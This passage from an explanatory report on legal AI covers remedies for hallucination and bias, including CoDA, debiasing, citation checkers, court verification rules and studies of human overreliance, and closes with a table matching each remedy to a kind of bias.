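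The last two rows suggest that the method could also help a RAG system follow the statute it has retrieved. However, none of the tests used legal questions, and both models have seven billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots. CoDA also became less effective as the imbalance grew, presumably because less of the rare fact was left to recover. If the model never learned Norland's deadline, CoDA has nothing to amplify and might promote a wrong number instead. A lawyer can't apply the method herself, because it needs the model's probabilities for each possible next word.

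### Debiasing

Debiasing means changing a model or its training so that it relies less on a person's group. The most relevant evidence comes from the summaries that invented a nationality to fit a person's name. Ladhak and colleagues reduced these errors by changing the summarisation training. Gupta and colleagues designed AdvSumm for the same problem. During training, it slightly changes the numbers that represent each word, which discourages the model from relying on any single cue, such as a name. They reported fewer invented nationalities with no loss in summary quality.

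So debiasing can improve source faithfulness. The model had been adding something that the text contradicted, so removing it loses nothing useful. But an overall quality score could hide a small loss of faithfulness elsewhere, since a single wrong fact hardly affects the score. Both studies also used older models and short texts about people rather than case files.

Training a model to avoid offensive content could make its summaries less faithful. If training penalises any sentence that links women with unreliability, a model summarising a 1911 judgment may leave out why the judge disbelieved a female witness. A fair test would therefore check whether the model still mixes up the people in a case when the facts contradict a stereotype, and whether it still reports prejudice that is in the source.

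Whether debiasing reduces accuracy depends on what the model is supposed to match. In the study of Chinese criminal judgments, the models whose predicted sentences came closest to the real ones also showed more bias. Removing the bias might make such a model worse at predicting what courts do, because the courts' own sentences may be unequal, but it would not make the model worse at stating what the law requires.

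Steed and colleagues found that debiasing a model before specialised training does little to reduce its bias afterwards, so a legal publisher that trains a debiased model on its own archive should test the finished product. A lawyer can run a crude version of this test by swapping the parties' names and backgrounds in a document and comparing the model's summaries of the two versions.

### Automatic citation checkers

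A citation checker looks up each authority in the finished text. It easily catches a case that does not exist, such as *Dunmore v. Castle Estates*. A real case cited for the wrong point is harder to catch. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gives an example from a court filing that cites *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly but attributes to it a sentence that is not in the opinion, about a lawyer's "nondelegable" duty.

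Verma tested fourteen model configurations on about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs. Each model received a passage and the text of the cited source, or only the cited page if the citation gave one, and had to classify whether that text supported the passage's point. Verma then corrupted some of the citations in three ways.

| Change to the citation | Caught, court opinions | Caught, briefs |
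|---|---|---|
| A case from an unrelated document | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Another case cited in the same document | 74–93% | Not tested |
| A different page of the same case | 37–61% | 52–83% |

*Harrow v. Pell*, a rent case cited for a rule about deposits, resembles the second kind of error. The models often accepted a wrong page because it discussed the same topic. When explicitly asked to verify the page, they detected these errors at a rate 10 to 28 percentage points higher on court opinions, but also raised more false alarms.

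That trade-off limits how useful a checker is. Suppose a brief has 100 citations, five of them to the wrong page. At the rates measured for court opinions, Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about two of the five and wrongly flag four good citations. GPT-4o would catch three and wrongly flag 33. Some of the missed citations may not be real errors, because the next page of an opinion often continues the same point. Three legal analysts who reviewed a sample agreed with the test's labels 84% to 88% of the time.

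Letting the checker search for itself raised GPT-5's recall from 58.2% to 84.4% in Liu and colleagues' test. But the system could take only 30 steps per excerpt, and running out of steps accounted for more than a third of the errors it missed in three of the five categories. The typical excerpt had only two citations, while the longest brief they collected had over 1,000.

Citation checkers can catch some errors caused by uneven coverage in the training data, such as an invented decision of a minor court, but they also flag real decisions that are missing from their database. If the Norland chatbot cites the old deposit statute for the twenty-one-day period, a checker that reads only that statute will approve the citation, because it needs a record of later amendments to catch the error. Citation checkers also can't catch a summary that confuses landlord and tenant, because it contains no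 citation to check.

### What courts require

Since no automatic remedy catches every error, courts hold whoever signs the document responsible. American lawyers already had this duty. According to Verma, two of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, on competence (1.1) and honesty towards the court (3.3), require them to check before filing that an authority supports their claim.

Florida has made the duty more explicit. From 15 June 2026, under the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026) and an accompanying opinion, anyone who signs a court document represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule applies to lawyers and to people representing themselves. After giving the signer notice and a chance to respond, a court may impose sanctions ranging from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

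The amendment does not mention AI. Several Florida circuits had required people to disclose their use of AI and certify the accuracy of what they filed. The court called these requirements reasonable but a "patchwork", barred them, and replaced them with one rule for every filing. That rule also covers fake cases that people make up, which mislead a judge just as much.

An older part of the rule requires good grounds for the document, but only to the best of the signer's "knowledge, information, and belief". The new part has no such limit, so even an honest mistake seems to breach it, although sanctions are optional. It is also unclear whether *Harrow v. Pell* counts as "accurately cited", since the case exists and the volume and page are right, but it does not support the point.

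Connecticut's rule applies specifically to generative AI. According to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, lawyers and self-represented people must independently verify all citations, authorities and evidence the technology produces, or risk losing the case. Because the rule includes evidence, it covers errors like the wrong moving date in the Norland reply, which Florida's new clause does not cover. Couloumbis (2026) reports in *PA courts weigh AI verification rules for filers* that a committee advising Pennsylvania's highest court was still considering a verification rule in November 2026.

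A duty to verify works only for people who can carry it out. A Florida tenant has the same duty as a law firm but lacks the firm's database subscription. Liu and colleagues note that commercial databases routinely charge up to $100 per search, while Canada has a free national one, CanLII. An Ontario tribunal could therefore tell a litigant that checking whether a case exists takes "a simple search on CanLII".

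### Do people catch the errors?

Even people with the right database may rely too much on an AI system, accepting its output without the checking it needs. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) studied this overreliance in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*. In eight tasks each, 34 participants edited AI-written answers to questions about company benefits, with the source document available. Hallucinations in some of the answers significantly lowered the quality of the final text.

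The researchers also tried three ways of making people think before relying on the AI, such as having them write their own answer before seeing the AI's. These measures improved the text overall but did not reliably cancel the effect of the hallucinations. Some participants wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's answer to it, even when the two conflicted. A lawyer who did this would write "thirty days" from the statute and then paste in an AI paragraph that says twenty-one. The participants were not lawyers facing sanctions, so the result may overstate the problem in legal work.

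People don't necessarily correct social bias either. Gultekin-Várkonyi cites a study in which 122 American managers tended to follow a hiring algorithm's biased recommendations. She also cites Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations reduce overreliance when they make an answer easier to check. This favours legal tools that link to the exact page over those that give a persuasive paragraph. A link would help with the deposit deadline, which can be checked on one page, but less with a biased summary, because finding the error may mean reading the whole file.

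### The argument for avoiding generative AI in law

Gultekin-Várkonyi concludes from evidence like this that lawyers and judges should not use these systems until hallucination and overreliance are completely solved, which she considers impossible. She argues that the two problems reinforce each other. A system built to predict words will produce some falsehoods, and people are less likely to look for them because it writes fluently and confidently. Human oversight then fails where the law relies on it. As an example, she describes a Turkish enforcement office that preferred a chatbot's calculation of rent to undisputed documents, though her source is a LinkedIn post. She adds that checking an answer can take more effort than doing the work by hand.

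That last point holds for some tasks. If the Norland lawyer only wants the deposit deadline, she has to read the statute to check the answer, which is all she would have done without the AI. But she can save time on a long brief. Checking 20 citations at six minutes each takes two hours. If preparing an AI draft takes half an hour and writing the brief by hand would have taken five hours, she saves two and a half hours.

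Banning legal AI until its problems are completely solved would also hold it to a standard that people do not meet, since the older briefs that Liu and colleagues examined contain human errors. Without a chatbot, people who have no lawyer may get no help at all. Liu and colleagues warn that if courts keep raising sanctions without improving access to the law, these people may give up AI while firms with paid databases keep using it. The researchers would prefer free case law, better checkers and clear guidance for people who represent themselves.

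This reply is strong for work that somebody can check. It is weaker for the people it is most meant to help, because they are the least able to check anything, at least until the free databases exist. It hardly applies to judicial decisions, because a biased ruling may contain only correct citations and accurate facts. The case for restraint is therefore most convincing where a biased answer would pass every check.

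### Remedies and causes

The table pairs each remedy with each of the three kinds of bias. "Open" marks a combination that none of these studies tested, though other studies may have.

| Remedy | Coverage skew | Spurious correlation | Social bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Helped most with less populous states, but the index and ranking can be skewed | Supplying the facts removed most errors about similar scientists | Open; the facts are already in the file |
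| Repeated sampling | Catches many guesses, but slightly worsened answers on overshadowed facts | Fails when the correlation is strong | Open |
| Training to abstain | Catches most errors of ignorance | Catches a minority of association errors, and fewer as the correlation strengthens | Open; high confidence suggests it would miss many |
| Penalties for wrong guesses | Open | Open; a confident model would still answer | Open |
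| Rebalanced or counterfactual data | Worked with made-up facts | Worked with imaginary people | Open |
| CoDA | Raised accuracy by 22 to 28 percentage points on overshadowed facts | Open | Open |
| Debiasing | Open | Reduced invented nationalities in older models | Same evidence, if the link between name and nationality counts as social bias |
| Citation checkers | Catch invented cases, with false alarms where the database is thin | Open | Open; often there is no citation to check |
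| Human verification | Open; depends on access to current law | Open | Managers tended to follow biased hiring advice |
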